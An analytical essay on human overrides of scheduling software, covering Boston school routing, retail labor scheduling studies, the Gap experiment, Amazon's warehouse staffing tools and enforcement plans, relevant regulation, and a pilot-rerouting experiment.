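AlphaRoute grew out of a more successful project in Boston. In the winter of 2016, Boston's school district launched a competition for better bus routes, which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues (2020) describe the team's algorithm in *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. It assigns students to stops, combines the stops into routes and assigns buses to the routes. Boston cut its bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017 and used the algorithm again the following year.

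The program took 30 minutes to do what had taken ten staff members 3,000 hours, according to The 74. That speed leaves people more time to check the results, and Boston's transportation officials vetted and adjusted the routes before using them. Boston also sought a much smaller cut than Louisville did, 7% compared with 22% or more, which left more room for mistakes.

Boston's success story comes largely from people with a stake in it. Dimitris Bertsimas, the MIT professor who led the team, co-founded AlphaRoute. Hanlon, another co-author, was then Boston's chief operating officer and later ran the company. In 2023 a Boston spokesperson told Loller and colleagues that the district had only ever used routing software "in a limited capacity".

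The same team also optimized Boston's school start times. The proposal would have let most high school students start later but made many younger children start much earlier. Parents protested, and the district withdrew the new times but kept working with the researchers on its routes, since the improved routes also worked with the old start times. Louisville couldn't separate its routes from its start times so easily, because its plan needed three start times to run with so few buses.

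Boston's parents had another advantage over Louisville's, because start times are easier to judge in advance than bus routes. Parents know when they start work and who can look after a child in the afternoon, so they can judge a start time months ahead. Louisville's parents also saw the start times in advance and raised concerns about childcare, but they couldn't tell from those times whether a bus could reach three schools in one morning. The routes became public only 16 days before school opened.

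The Boston protesters corrected the software's goal, not its calculations. In a 2019 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues wrote that their method would let leaders follow "an objective standard agreed on by the community" instead of the whims of interest groups. The protests showed that the community hadn't agreed on one. Parents also had information about their own mornings that the software lacked, which is a good reason to override its plan.

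But each family, like the crew scheduler at the toy airline, could see only its own part of the plan. "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture," Bertsimas told K-12 Dive. Withdrawing the plan hurt teenagers, who kept their early starts. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that middle and high schools start no earlier than 8:30, because earlier starts reduce adolescents' sleep. The district also gave up whatever the new times would have saved. The protests were a poor measure of whether the gains outweighed the losses, because people usually object more loudly to losing something than to missing a benefit they have never had.

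Boston could have put the parents' objection into the model, for example by limiting how much earlier any school could start, and rerun the program. That would probably have saved less money and helped fewer teenagers, but it might have kept some of the benefit. AlphaRoute later asked Louisville for such a limit in a questionnaire. The district answered that one hour would be ideal, but that the company could start its analysis with no limit. In the final timetable, two schools' start times moved by two hours.

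## Grocery and clothing stores: managers who change the software's shifts

Boston's parents had to persuade the district to withdraw its new start times, but store managers can usually change a schedule themselves before posting it, and they often do. Retail therefore offers good evidence on how often people override scheduling software. The evidence on how good their changes are is weaker.

Caleb Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo studied whether head offices should let managers override software that forecasts demand and schedules labor. They analyzed five years of company records from a grocery chain with more than 500 stores, which used a commercial program for both tasks. Harvard Business School lists their working paper, *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, in versions from December 2022 and April 2024.

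Kwon (2024), in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, says the study examines how managers can raise labor productivity, which in a shop usually means sales per hour worked, by overriding the program. This description still allows for many overrides that do nothing or do harm. The journal *Management Science* had asked for a revision of the first version, but in 2026 *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, a study of Los Angeles, still cites the research as a working paper, titled *Human-algorithm interactions in labor scheduling decisions*.

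### How often managers override

A manager who disagrees with such a program can change its forecast or its shifts. In the Kronos example, 900 items in a quarter of an hour require four cashiers, at four seconds an item. If the manager raises the forecast to 1,080 items, scanning takes 4,320 seconds, so the program rebuilds the schedule with five cashiers and applies all its rules again. A manager who adds the fifth cashier by hand gets the same headcount, but may give somebody too little rest or leave a gap on another day. Changing the forecast works better when the manager knows something about demand, but it doesn't help when the manager knows something about a person, such as that a cashier has an exam on Thursday.

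Estimates of how often managers override scheduling software range from about half the time to 84%. Managers override commercial systems 66% of the time, according to C5i's *Managing Labor in Retail Stores and Supply Chain*, a write-up of a webinar with Raman, who advises the analytics company. Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics* puts the rate at 84%, from a study of 99 million shifts. Indeavor sells scheduling software and took the number from a Harvard article about the research. In 2015, managers at the department store chain Belk overrode its automated schedules about half the time, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Optimizing work schedules*.

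All three figures are second-hand, and none of the accounts defines an override. C5i's write-up also mentions a dataset of over a trillion shifts, which would be more than 70,000 for each of the 14 million US retail employees it cites. That is presumably a mistake, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 66% figure.

The definition matters because a count of overrides doesn't measure their size. In a schedule of 100 eight-hour shifts, a manager who shortens 84 of them by 15 minutes overrides 84% of the shifts but removes only 21 of the 800 hours. A manager who cancels ten shifts overrides 10% and removes 80 hours. A single problem can also cause several overrides, since moving one cashier to Friday may mean moving another to Thursday.

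Even so, rates of 50% to 84% make it unlikely that managers post whatever the program produces. They are also more informative than the 26% figure from SWISS, which left out the suggestions that controllers rejected. The store figures still give little indication of why managers left the other shifts alone. A manager may have checked those shifts and agreed with them, or may have run out of time.

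Managers have good reason to distrust the details of a forecast. C5i puts the error in labor forecasts at less than 1% over a year but up to 50% for a single hour. Part of this increase is unavoidable. Suppose a store expects 10,000 customers in a 100-hour week, they arrive independently of one another, and the forecaster knows the true average exactly. If $n$ is the number of customers expected in a period, chance alone produces a typical error of about

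$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

That is 1% for the week, 10% for an hour with 100 customers and 20% for 15 minutes with 25. Starbucks was scheduling in 15-minute intervals in 2015, and for intervals that short even the most advanced systems were wrong at least as often as they were right, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler.

A 50% error in an hour is too large for chance alone in a store that busy. Much of the error beyond chance probably comes from weather, promotions or a competitor's sale, which a manager may hear about even if the program has no data on them. Managers could improve the schedule by acting on such news, but not by trying to predict the random part of the error, however experienced they are.

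### The schedule that never ran

A store's records alone can't show whether a manager was right to change the software's schedule, because nobody observes what would have happened without the change.

Suppose a program schedules ten people for eight hours each on a Saturday, when the store normally sells $16,000 of goods. The manager has heard about a street fair and schedules 12 people instead. The store sells $21,120 that day. Sales per hour worked rise from the usual $200 to $220, so the override looks like a success.

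But the fair would have brought in customers anyway. If $Y$ is what ten people would have sold that day, the difference in the records has two parts:

$$\underbrace{21{,}120-16{,}000}_{\text{what the records show}}=\underbrace{(21{,}120-Y)}_{\text{effect of the override}}+\underbrace{(Y-16{,}000)}_{\text{effect of the fair}}.$$

The store knows only the total, $5,120. The two extra people cost it 16 hours' pay, or $320 at $20 an hour. If the store keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar of sales before wages, the manager's decision could have been good or bad:

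| What ten people would have sold | Extra sales from the override | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $3,120 | $460 gain |
| $19,840 | $1,280 | None |
| $21,120 | $0 | $320 loss |

All three rows fit the same records. In the first row, ten people couldn't have kept up, and customers would have given up waiting in line. In the last row, two extra people had nothing to do.

In the first row, 10 people selling $18,000 would have averaged $225 each per hour, more than the $220 that 12 people averaged. The override therefore lowered labor productivity even though it raised profit. A researcher who knew both outcomes but compared only sales per hour could wrongly conclude that the override was a mistake.

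Rain could also have kept everyone away from the fair. The 12 people working would then have sold perhaps $16,000, or $167 an hour. The override would look foolish in the records, even though adding staff may have been the best choice when the manager had to decide on Thursday.

Five years of data from hundreds of stores help with some of this. Researchers can compare a store with itself in other weeks to remove lasting differences such as size and neighborhood, and compare stores in the same week to remove the effect of Christmas. Neither comparison removes the effect of the street fair, because the fair caused the override. More detailed records have the same limit. For another study, also listed by Harvard Business School, Kwon and Raman analyzed 25.5 million time cards from more than 500 US grocery stores. Time cards show who came to work and when, but not how the day would have gone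 with other people on duty.

Comparing the software's schedules with the managers' on paper doesn't solve the problem either. *A Mixed-Integer Linear Program to create the shifts in a supermarket* (2024) makes this comparison for three weeks at a medium-to-large store. The solver had a time limit of one hour, while the managers needed about six. Its schedules covered about 10% more of the demand in each department on average and broke no rules, whereas the managers' schedules broke them quite often.

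The saving in managers' time is real, and the broken rules are evidence against the managers, unless employees had agreed to some of the exceptions. The coverage figure is less convincing because it compares each schedule with forecast demand, so any override based on better information than the forecast counts as a mistake. If a manager knows that Tuesday's delivery will come on Wednesday and moves two people to meet it, the schedule is marked short on Tuesday and gets no credit for Wednesday.

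Belk's gross profits rose by 2% within a few months after it let managers override the software's schedules, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the overrides or a good season caused the increase.

A chain could separate them with an experiment that lets managers override the program in randomly chosen stores and locks the schedule in the others. Street fairs would then be about equally common in both groups. A spare parts chain tested something similar for stock. Letting merchants adjust the forecasts that its inventory program used raised profitability by 4.92%, according to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. Such an experiment measures the average effect of allowing overrides, but it can't show whether a particular manager's override last Saturday was right.

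Stores can test changes to a forecast more easily. They can save both the program's forecast and the manager's, then count the people who come in. If the program predicted 1,000 customers, the manager predicted 1,300 and 1,250 came, the manager was closer. This works because the number of visitors on a given day hardly depends on how many cashiers are working. Sales are a worse measure because a long line can make customers leave without buying. Stores can't test a change to a shift this way, so a chain that wants to learn from overrides has some reason to prefer that managers change the forecast where they can.

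### Correct calculations on wrong data

A scheduling program also needs to know who can work when, who is trained for which job, and how long each task takes. *The impact of input inaccuracy on leveraging AI tools* (Kwon, Moreno and Raman, 2025), a working paper about labor scheduling, examines what happens when such information is wrong. C5i says managers lose time correcting schedules built on inaccurate data. Indeavor blames the 84% override rate on wrong inputs and unforeseen exceptions.

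A few bad records can spoil many assignments. Suppose a store has 50 employees and needs six on Saturday evening. The program's records show only ten as available, and four of those ten records are out of date. If the program picks six of the ten at random, an average of 2.4 people, or 40% of the shift, can't come, even though only 8% of the store's employees have a wrong record.

The errors are most common on unpopular shifts because the program assigns only people who are listed as available. An employee who said when hired that they could work at any time, and never updated the form, is especially likely to be given a Saturday shift.

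Suppose one of the six is Dana, a cashier who began an evening class in September, and the program still lists her as free in the evenings. Its calculation is correct, and there may be no better schedule given the data it has. A manager who posts the schedule is deferring to an outdated record. Now suppose every record is right, but the program rounds 4.8 cashiers down to four, so the manager who posts the schedule is accepting a bad calculation. The store is short a cashier in both cases, but different people can catch the two errors, and they need different fixes.

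Dana can spot the first mistake immediately, but a specialist at head office could study the program for a month without finding it. A better solver wouldn't help, because it would use the same record and might put Dana on the same shift. Checking every employee's availability won't reveal the rounding error, and a manager who sees long lines may not guess the cause. A specialist, however, could find it by giving the program a few simple problems with known answers.

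An override fixes Dana's problem for only one week, because the program can make the same assignment next Saturday if the manager swaps two names without correcting the record. Correcting the record prevents the error in future schedules, but a busy manager may find the swap quicker or may lack permission to edit the record. A store can therefore have a high override rate for years without the program's schedules getting any better. A store's records go out of date much more slowly than Southwest's crew records did in 2022, so the manager usually has time to fix them.

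Wrong inputs probably can't explain all of an 84% override rate. In the example they ruin 40% of a difficult shift, but they would do less damage on a weekday morning, when many people really are free. Reaching 84% through wrong inputs alone would require very poor records, several changes for every error, or a definition of "override" that counts small edits. Indeavor also has a commercial interest in this explanation, because it sells software to correct wrong inputs.

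Before a head office decides what to do about overrides, it needs to know why managers make them. Amazon's warehouse managers frequently overrode its staffing recommendations, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, and the company has planned to limit such overrides. Limits may help if managers are overriding out of habit, but if they are mostly correcting records like Dana's, limits will leave shifts uncovered until somebody fixes the data.

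### The Gap experiment

A program can optimize for the wrong goal even with perfect data and a correct calculation. The best evidence of this in retail comes from a randomized experiment in 28 stores of the clothing retailer Gap around San Francisco and Chicago, which ran from November 2015 to August 2016. Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues published the results in 2022 as *Doing Well by Doing Good*.

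The researchers wanted workers to have more consistent and predictable schedules, enough hours, and more say. According to the Aspen Institute, the changes included fewer different start and end times, similar shifts from week to week, and a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week for some workers. Head office also paid for extra staff at selected stores when those stores were shorthanded.

With the changes, sales rose by 3.2% and hours of labor fell by 1.8%, so sales per hour of labor rose by 5.1%. Under the usual theory, the changes should have cost money, because they left managers less freedom to match staff to customers.

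The experiment compared stores by the group they were assigned to, whether or not their managers carried out the changes. This avoids overstating the effect by counting only the most enthusiastic managers. If some managers made few of the changes, full compliance might have raised productivity by more than 5.1%.

In an earlier summary, UNC Kenan-Flagler, where Kesavan teaches, reported a 7% rise in median sales, worth an estimated $2.9 million across 19 stores over 35 weeks, or about $4,400 per store each week. The later 3.2% figure is safer because it comes from the full analysis. The productivity gain was about 5% in both accounts. But with only 28 stores, a few unusual ones could have moved the averages noticeably, and because Gap introduced the changes together, researchers can't tell from the experiment which of them worked.

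Much of the fall in labor hours came from employees keeping to their schedules. When one employee arrives late, a colleague may have to stay longer, which delays that colleague's break and then someone else's. The researchers call the resulting losses "paper cuts" to the labor budget. They also attribute part of the fall to better-run stores and greater effort by employees.

Scheduling programs usually treat attendance as something that the schedule can't affect. A simple version of their objective is

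$$\text{minimize } \sum_t \big[\,w\,s_t + u\max(0,\; d_t - s_t)\,\big],$$

where $s_t$ is the number of people scheduled in period $t$, $d_t$ is the number the forecast calls for, $w$ is the wage and $u$ is the cost of being one person short. The formula assumes that all $s_t$ people turn up. Gap's results suggest that the share who turn up on time depends on the schedule itself.

Suppose a store needs 100 hours of work. An erratic schedule that follows the forecast closely uses 100 hours but loses 10% of them to absences. A steadier schedule fits the forecast less well, so it uses 104 hours, of which absences take 4%. The program selects the erratic schedule because it schedules four fewer hours, and the store gets 90 hours of work instead of almost 100.

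A manager who overrides the program so that someone can keep their usual Tuesdays makes the schedule worse by the program's measure, but the change may still be the right decision. The program's owner could get some of the same benefit by adding a penalty for irregular shifts to the objective. The experiment shows that a close fit to forecast demand is a poor measure of a store's performance. It tested scheduling practices, so it doesn't show how Gap had configured its software or how good its managers' earlier overrides were.

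Grocery research partly supports this conclusion. Kwon finds that inconsistent schedules can increase lateness and absence, which fits the Gap results. But Kwon also suggests that flexible scheduling may be a key driver of labor productivity, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. Both could be true if some schedule changes are much more useful than others. A manager may be justified in disrupting two people's weekend to add staff for a street fair, but probably not to match a random dip in business on last month's Saturdays. The type of store may matter too, since a clothing shop can leave sweaters unfolded for an hour more easily than a supermarket can leave a register unstaffed.

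### What unpredictable shifts do to workers

Just-in-time scheduling matches staffing closely to expected demand, often with late changes. It saves wages in slow hours by giving workers unpredictable hours. Women of color experience it disproportionately, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*. UNC Kenan-Flagler's 2015 article describes Starbucks baristas who closed a store at night and reopened it within five hours. Workers who got a week's notice or less of their schedules were less satisfied with their jobs and had trouble finding childcare.

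A Wharton study found that 30 days of highly variable shifts in a year raise a worker's chance of quitting by 20%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The largest recent analysis, a 2025 working paper by Apaolaza, Gallino and Kwon called *What makes scheduling "responsible"?*, covers 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million people at 20 US retail chains. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) explain the results to managers in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*.

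On average, the chains kept 52% of their employees from one year to the next, ranging from 30% to 73%. Chains that gave two to three weeks' notice of shifts lost about 5% of their workers each month, while those that gave less than a week lost 7% to 8%. If everyone were equally likely to leave, about 54% of workers would still be there after a year at the lower rate, compared with 37% to 42% at the higher rates.

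Advance notice of schedules explains only part of the difference in turnover between chains. One chain with a 12-day notice period lost fewer than 4% of its workers a month, while another with a similar period lost nearly twice as many. The share of schedule-change requests that managers approved varied even more, from below 50% to nearly 100%. Chains that combined high approval with long notice had almost half the turnover of less flexible ones, but the chain with the lowest turnover approved only two thirds of requests. At two of the retailers, scheduling had almost no effect on turnover.

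To find out which features of a schedule predict quitting, the researchers started with 166 measures and used a method called LASSO. It looks for the weights $\beta_k$ that minimize

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{166}|\beta_k|.$$

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so measures that add little to the prediction get a weight of exactly zero and drop out. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer measures.

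The surviving measures differed by group. Short rests, long runs of workdays and unstable start times mattered most to part-time and newer employees, while fairness and consistency mattered more to full-time and longer-serving employees. The strongest predictor in the Midwest and the South was irregular schedules, and on the coasts it was whether some workers regularly got better shifts or earlier notice than their colleagues.

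These patterns are predictions and don't prove that changing a schedule would keep people in their jobs. Chains that give long notice may also pay better or have kinder managers. When two measures rise and fall together, as short notice and irregular hours may well do, LASSO can also keep one and drop the other almost by chance, so a list of causes for one group of workers in one state may be less stable than it looks. Gallino and Apaolaza recommend testing changes at a few sites before extending them, which would deal with both problems. The Gap experiment makes it more plausible that some of the link is causal, though it measured productivity rather than turnover.

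Turnover is another cost that a program may leave out. In a store with 40 employees, cutting monthly turnover from 7.5% to 5% would mean one fewer departure a month. Gallino and Apaolaza cite estimates that replacing a frontline worker costs 50% to 200% of annual pay. For somebody earning $16,000 a year, even the low end is $8,000, which seems high for a job people learn in a few weeks. But even if the cost were a tenth of that, preventing one departure would save $800, enough to pay for 40 extra hours of work a month at $20 an hour to make schedules steadier.

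"Fair workweek" laws in some cities typically require two weeks' notice of schedules and extra pay for last-minute changes. This protects workers from erratic scheduling by software or managers, but it also makes some good overrides more expensive. A manager who hears about a street fair two days ahead has to weigh the extra pay, on top of wages, when deciding whether to add staff.

Gallino and Apaolaza argue that only store managers can understand who is juggling childcare, who has a two-hour commute and who wants more shifts. "Only" is too strong, because employees could enter much of this in an app for the program to use. An app might also have caught Dana's evening class sooner than the manager did. But people don't record everything that affects when they can work, and some will tell a manager they trust about a sick parent but not want it in the company's database.

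## Amazon warehouses, 2026: limiting managers' power to override

In July 2026, Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and Slack messages, that Amazon warehouse managers had been ignoring or dodging new staffing software and that the company's planners wanted to make the software's recommendations binding. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an article in Chinese, summarizes the report at length.

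### The staffing tools

The documents describe a program called DOPLERS, which calculates how many people each job needs, and another called Full Facility Load Balancing, which recommends moving people between jobs during a shift. A third, Right Link Station, automatically records when workers in support roles sign in.

Amazon's Full Facility Load Balancing tool forecasts package volumes and recalculates staffing about every three minutes, according to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The pilot targets the loading of packages into outbound carts, and Amazon aimed to extend the tool during 2026 to all its North American fulfillment centers that have robots, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026).

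Amazon's planners projected that the tool could save nearly seven million hours of labor and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so they probably multiplied the hours by an hourly labor cost. The hours equal roughly 3,500 full-time jobs. The projection assumes that warehouses would ship just as many packages without those hours, which a pilot needs to test. Amazon says the figures came from hypothetical models.

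### What the managers objected to

Managers complained that the software overreacted to brief dips in package volume and recommended cutting staff who were still needed. Amazon had run into the same problem with an earlier staffing program, AutoFlow, which updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. In spring 2019 the company told managers at its flagship warehouse in Kent, Washington, to rely on AutoFlow. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that the program at first sent workers to new stations after modest shifts in demand, then sent them back a couple of hours later.

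More frequent updates can make such overreactions worse. Suppose packages arrive independently at a station with 20 workers, averaging 500 every 15 minutes. Chance alone typically moves the 15-minute total by about 4.5%, less than one person's work. Over three minutes, the average is 100 packages, and chance typically moves the total by 10%, or two people's work. A program that followed only the latest count would keep moving two people back and forth. Full Facility Load Balancing also uses forecasts, which should reduce the problem. Amazon could reduce it further by moving people only when a gap is likely to last longer than the walk to another station and back.

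Other managers said the software pulled workers away from urgent areas. One blamed it for packages that kept circulating through the building instead of being processed the first time, and wanted it switched off until Amazon fixed it. These managers may have had private information, since someone on the floor can see a jam before it shows up in the data. But an area manager sees only part of the building, like the crew scheduler who looks at one line of the toy airline's plan. Taking two people from a busy station may be right if another station is about to block the whole conveyor.

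Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes another manager, who asked on Slack whether the software accounted for Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, being much better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67 and under five feet tall. A program that only counts workers would treat the two as interchangeable. If Henry handled 120 packages an hour and Henrietta 80, swapping them would keep both stations fully staffed but reduce output at Henry's station by 40 packages an hour. The manager has a point about individual differences, though a worker's measured speed would be a better guide than size and age.

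Some complaints were about technical faults. Managers said they couldn't reassign idle workers, and that workers couldn't take new tasks while different systems were synchronizing. Amazon's engineers could confirm and fix such faults without first deciding whether managers or software allocate staff better.

### Workarounds and the plan for enforcement

Some managers kept more people in their areas than the software recommended, because they expected more work or wanted to protect their area's productivity. Amazon's planners acknowledged in the documents that some sites overstaffed, edited time records by hand to hide hours, and exploited loopholes in the system. Managers could easily hide extra workers by recording them in support roles, since people recorded there can still help load carts. It is unclear whether any of the edits affected workers' pay.

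Managers also asked for a way to switch off the automatic controls, either centrally or through an off switch for site leaders. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one warehouse manager asked for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to suspend it. So people could still stop the software, but a warehouse manager had to ask a colleague to do it.

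The planners concluded that good recommendations were not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. They planned to track overrides more closely, then limit how far managers could depart from a recommendation. They would judge success in 2026 partly by a fall in manual staffing changes, and one document called "hard enforcement" the "end goal for 2026".

Enforcement also raises the question of who is responsible for the results. Paul Drecksler, who writes Shopifreaks, points out that it is hard to get managers to trust software's decisions while holding them accountable for those decisions. A manager who expects to be blamed for a late truck no matter who chose the staffing has a strong reason to hide two spare workers.

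### Amazon's reply

An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that the article's central premise was wrong. The company was testing the technology at a small number of US warehouses to help managers adjust staffing as package volumes changed. Managers still made the final decisions, the spokesperson said, and the software gave them better information. It was meant to make staffing more consistent, not to replace their judgment.

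Amazon said that some of the quoted material came from an early planning document, which recorded isolated observations from the pilot and did not describe how the system currently worked. It said the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and that the Slack channel included only a few managers and was meant to collect constructive criticism. The company added that managers plan staffing using years of experience with shopping patterns, but that actual conditions always differ somewhat.

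The company also said that refining the software would take time and repeated testing, so it was too early to draw broad conclusions. It wanted to learn what worked for employees, and would make changes based on test results and their feedback before any wider rollout. The rollout plans could still change, and the projected savings were theoretical.

Much of this is consistent with the documents, because Amazon was describing the current pilot and the planners were describing what they wanted next. A feedback channel naturally collects complaints, so the messages can't show how common the problems were. Unlike the research on stores, the published accounts didn't include an override rate. But the planners took overrides seriously enough to make enforcement a main goal, and the request to turn enforcement off shows that Amazon had already tested enforcement as well as advice.

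Amazon publicly presents a newer system as advisory too. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced a holiday-season pilot of Project Eluna, an AI system, at a warehouse in Tennessee. Managers could ask it where to move people to avoid a bottleneck, and it would recommend an answer.

It isn't publicly known whether Amazon has reached its enforcement goal. According to later reporting, the company is planning delivery stations that would need far fewer staffing decisions. *Amazon eyes 'fully automated' delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes the effort, Project Tetromino, based on another internal document that Business Insider obtained.

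### Can Amazon measure accuracy without enforcement?

The planners argued that without enforcement, Amazon could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy. They were partly right because, as with store schedules, nobody sees how a recommendation would have worked once a manager changes it. Looking only at the recommendations managers followed doesn't help much, because those are mostly the ones they already found sensible.

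Partial compliance can also make a good plan look bad. Suppose the software recommends moving four people from packing to loading, and the packing manager releases only one. Loading falls behind, although four people might have been enough. An engineer who sees the recommendation followed by a delay in the records might wrongly blame the forecast.

Amazon can check some of the software's accuracy even when managers don't follow it. It can compare the package forecast with the packages that arrive, and check whether workers the software lists as free are actually free. It needs managers to carry out the software's moves only to measure the effect of moving people.

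If Amazon enforced the recommendations everywhere, it would have no manager-run warehouses left for comparison, so it couldn't tell whether managers would have done better. Comparing results before and after the change wouldn't settle this, just as it didn't at the department store chain Belk.

The 2019 trial in Kent had this weakness. Managers could still override AutoFlow if something went wrong, but Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department, said the early message was to "let the train run into the wall" so that the developers could learn from it. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the software improved, which is a reason to let it make some mistakes. But Shobe believed the shipping team would have done better than the software, and a trial at a single site without a comparison group couldn't show whether he was right.

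Like the spare parts chain that tested overrides of its inventory program, Amazon could run an experiment. It could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen days at a few warehouses and let managers override them on the others. If $\sigma$ is the typical day-to-day variation in packages handled per hour of labor, and each group has $n$ days, the typical error in the measured difference is about

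$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With a variation of 10% and 200 days in each group, the error is 1%, so a true difference of 3% would probably be visible. Ten warehouses could supply those 400 days in 40 calendar days. The formula assumes that days are independent, but a bad Monday can leave packages for Tuesday. Amazon could deal with this by assigning whole weeks instead, which would take longer. It could also assign whole warehouses at random, but it would need many more of them because they differ in size and equipment.

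A randomized trial would do less damage than full enforcement if the software turned out to be bad, because it would affect only some days at a few sites. Managers could keep an emergency override during the trial. Analysts would still count any enforced day on which managers used it as enforced, just as the Gap researchers compared stores by their assigned group.

Amazon could learn even more by asking managers to request each override with a reason, then granting a random half of the requests that don't involve safety. Comparing the granted and refused requests would show how much overrides help when managers want them. Managers might usually be right about jams but wrong about brief dips in volume, in which case Amazon should block only some of their changes.

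### How a blocked override becomes false data

Enforcement also depends on accurate records of what people did. If managers get around a block by hiding workers, the software learns from records that attribute the work to the wrong number of people.

Suppose each worker can load 100 packages an hour. The software forecasts 1,000 packages an hour and assigns ten people, but 1,200 arrive. The manager tries to add two workers, and the software blocks the change. The manager then records two people in a support role and has them load packages anyway. All 1,200 packages go out on time, and the records show that ten people loaded 120 each.

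If this happens on half of all shifts, the average recorded speed rises to 110 packages an hour. The next time the software correctly forecasts 1,200 packages, it assigns 11 people to a job that needs 12. To keep up, the manager has to add a twelfth person and keep them off the records, which then show 11 people loading about 109 packages each and so appear to confirm the false speed.

The error can also spread if Amazon combines speeds from several warehouses. A manager who has never hidden anyone will then get 11 people as well. They can load only 1,100 packages an hour, which leaves 100 over, so that manager looks less efficient than the one who falsified the records.

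An open override would have given Amazon better information, because the log would show 12 people loading 1,200 packages and might include the reason, such as a truck that arrived early. Amazon plans to measure success by a fall in manual staffing changes, which makes it harder to notice when managers hide people. Manual changes fall when managers accept the software's recommendations, but also when they hide people instead of changing the staffing openly.

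Southwest's crew records were wrong in 2022 because schedulers couldn't update them fast enough. Falsified records can be harder to correct because they look complete. Automatic sign-ins such as Right Link Station's should catch some of them, but a sign-in shows where a person started work, not necessarily what they did for the next hour.

The documents don't prove that enforcement caused the hidden hours at Amazon. Some managers may have hidden them because of labor targets or to make their areas look productive. But stricter limits would give more managers a reason to hide hours, including those trying to fix a real shortage. Amazon could weaken that incentive by allowing a limited number of logged overrides and not blaming managers for missed targets on shifts the software staffed.

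### Legal limits on automated task allocation

Amazon's reported pilot programs are in the United States, where no federal law specifically restricts software that assigns tasks, though general employment law still applies. If Amazon responded to the complaint about Henry and Henrietta by using age to assign jobs, it could break the federal ban on age discrimination against workers aged 40 or over.

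California's privacy regulations on automated decisions fit the case more closely. They cover the assignment of work when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and employers that already use such software must comply by January 1, 2027. Employers must notify workers and explain on request how the software reached its decisions. In some cases they must also let workers opt out, except when the software is used only to assign work or set pay, works for its purpose and doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

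Under these regulations, a human counts as involved only if they can interpret the software's output, review it along with other relevant information, and change the decision. A tool that only advises a manager may therefore fall outside the rules, but it could fall under them once Amazon blocks overrides. Since January 1, 2022, California law has also barred warehouse quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks. That law limits how fast an employer can make people work at an understaffed station, but it doesn't regulate who gets sent there.

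The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to allocate tasks based on workers' behavior or personal traits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or override its output, and must be made aware of automation bias. The EU has postponed these requirements from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027.

A program that only counts how many people each station needs might fall outside this category, but one that learned how fast Henry and Henrietta work would probably be included. Fixing one of the managers' complaints could therefore give them a legal right in Europe to override the software.

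Two other EU laws are less relevant to warehouses. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Sending someone to another station for an hour probably isn't significant enough. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, requires human oversight of automated decisions about people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery apps. It generally doesn't cover a warehouse's ordinary employees.

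## Experiments on accepting or changing a computer's plan

Amazon's records can't show whether managers are right to change a program's plan, but experiments in other kinds of work provide better evidence. In some, people solve the same problem with different amounts of computer advice. In others, a company carries out its employees' overrides in some places and ignores them elsewhere. None of the experiments involves crew schedules, although the oldest involves rerouting flights.

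### Thirty pilots and a poor route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about an hour and a half learning a planning program, then worked through four cases. The program showed current weather and a one-hour forecast, and calculated each route's fuel use and arrival time.

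The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. Pilots using the sketching version drew every route themselves by clicking on navigation points. The on-request version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had all of these features and also displayed a suggested route as soon as a case began.

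In the third case, the program's suggestion was poor. A flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, had to get past scattered thunderstorms, some reaching 10,000 feet above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The program suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly and merge, but the program treated the forecast as certain. A western route was better, and the program would suggest it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain.

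| Version | Took the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Four acceptances against one is weak evidence that the version affected pilots' choices. If it made no difference whether pilots used the automatic or the sketching version, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 30% of the time. The experiment would have needed about 32 pilots for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true acceptance rates of 10% and 40%.

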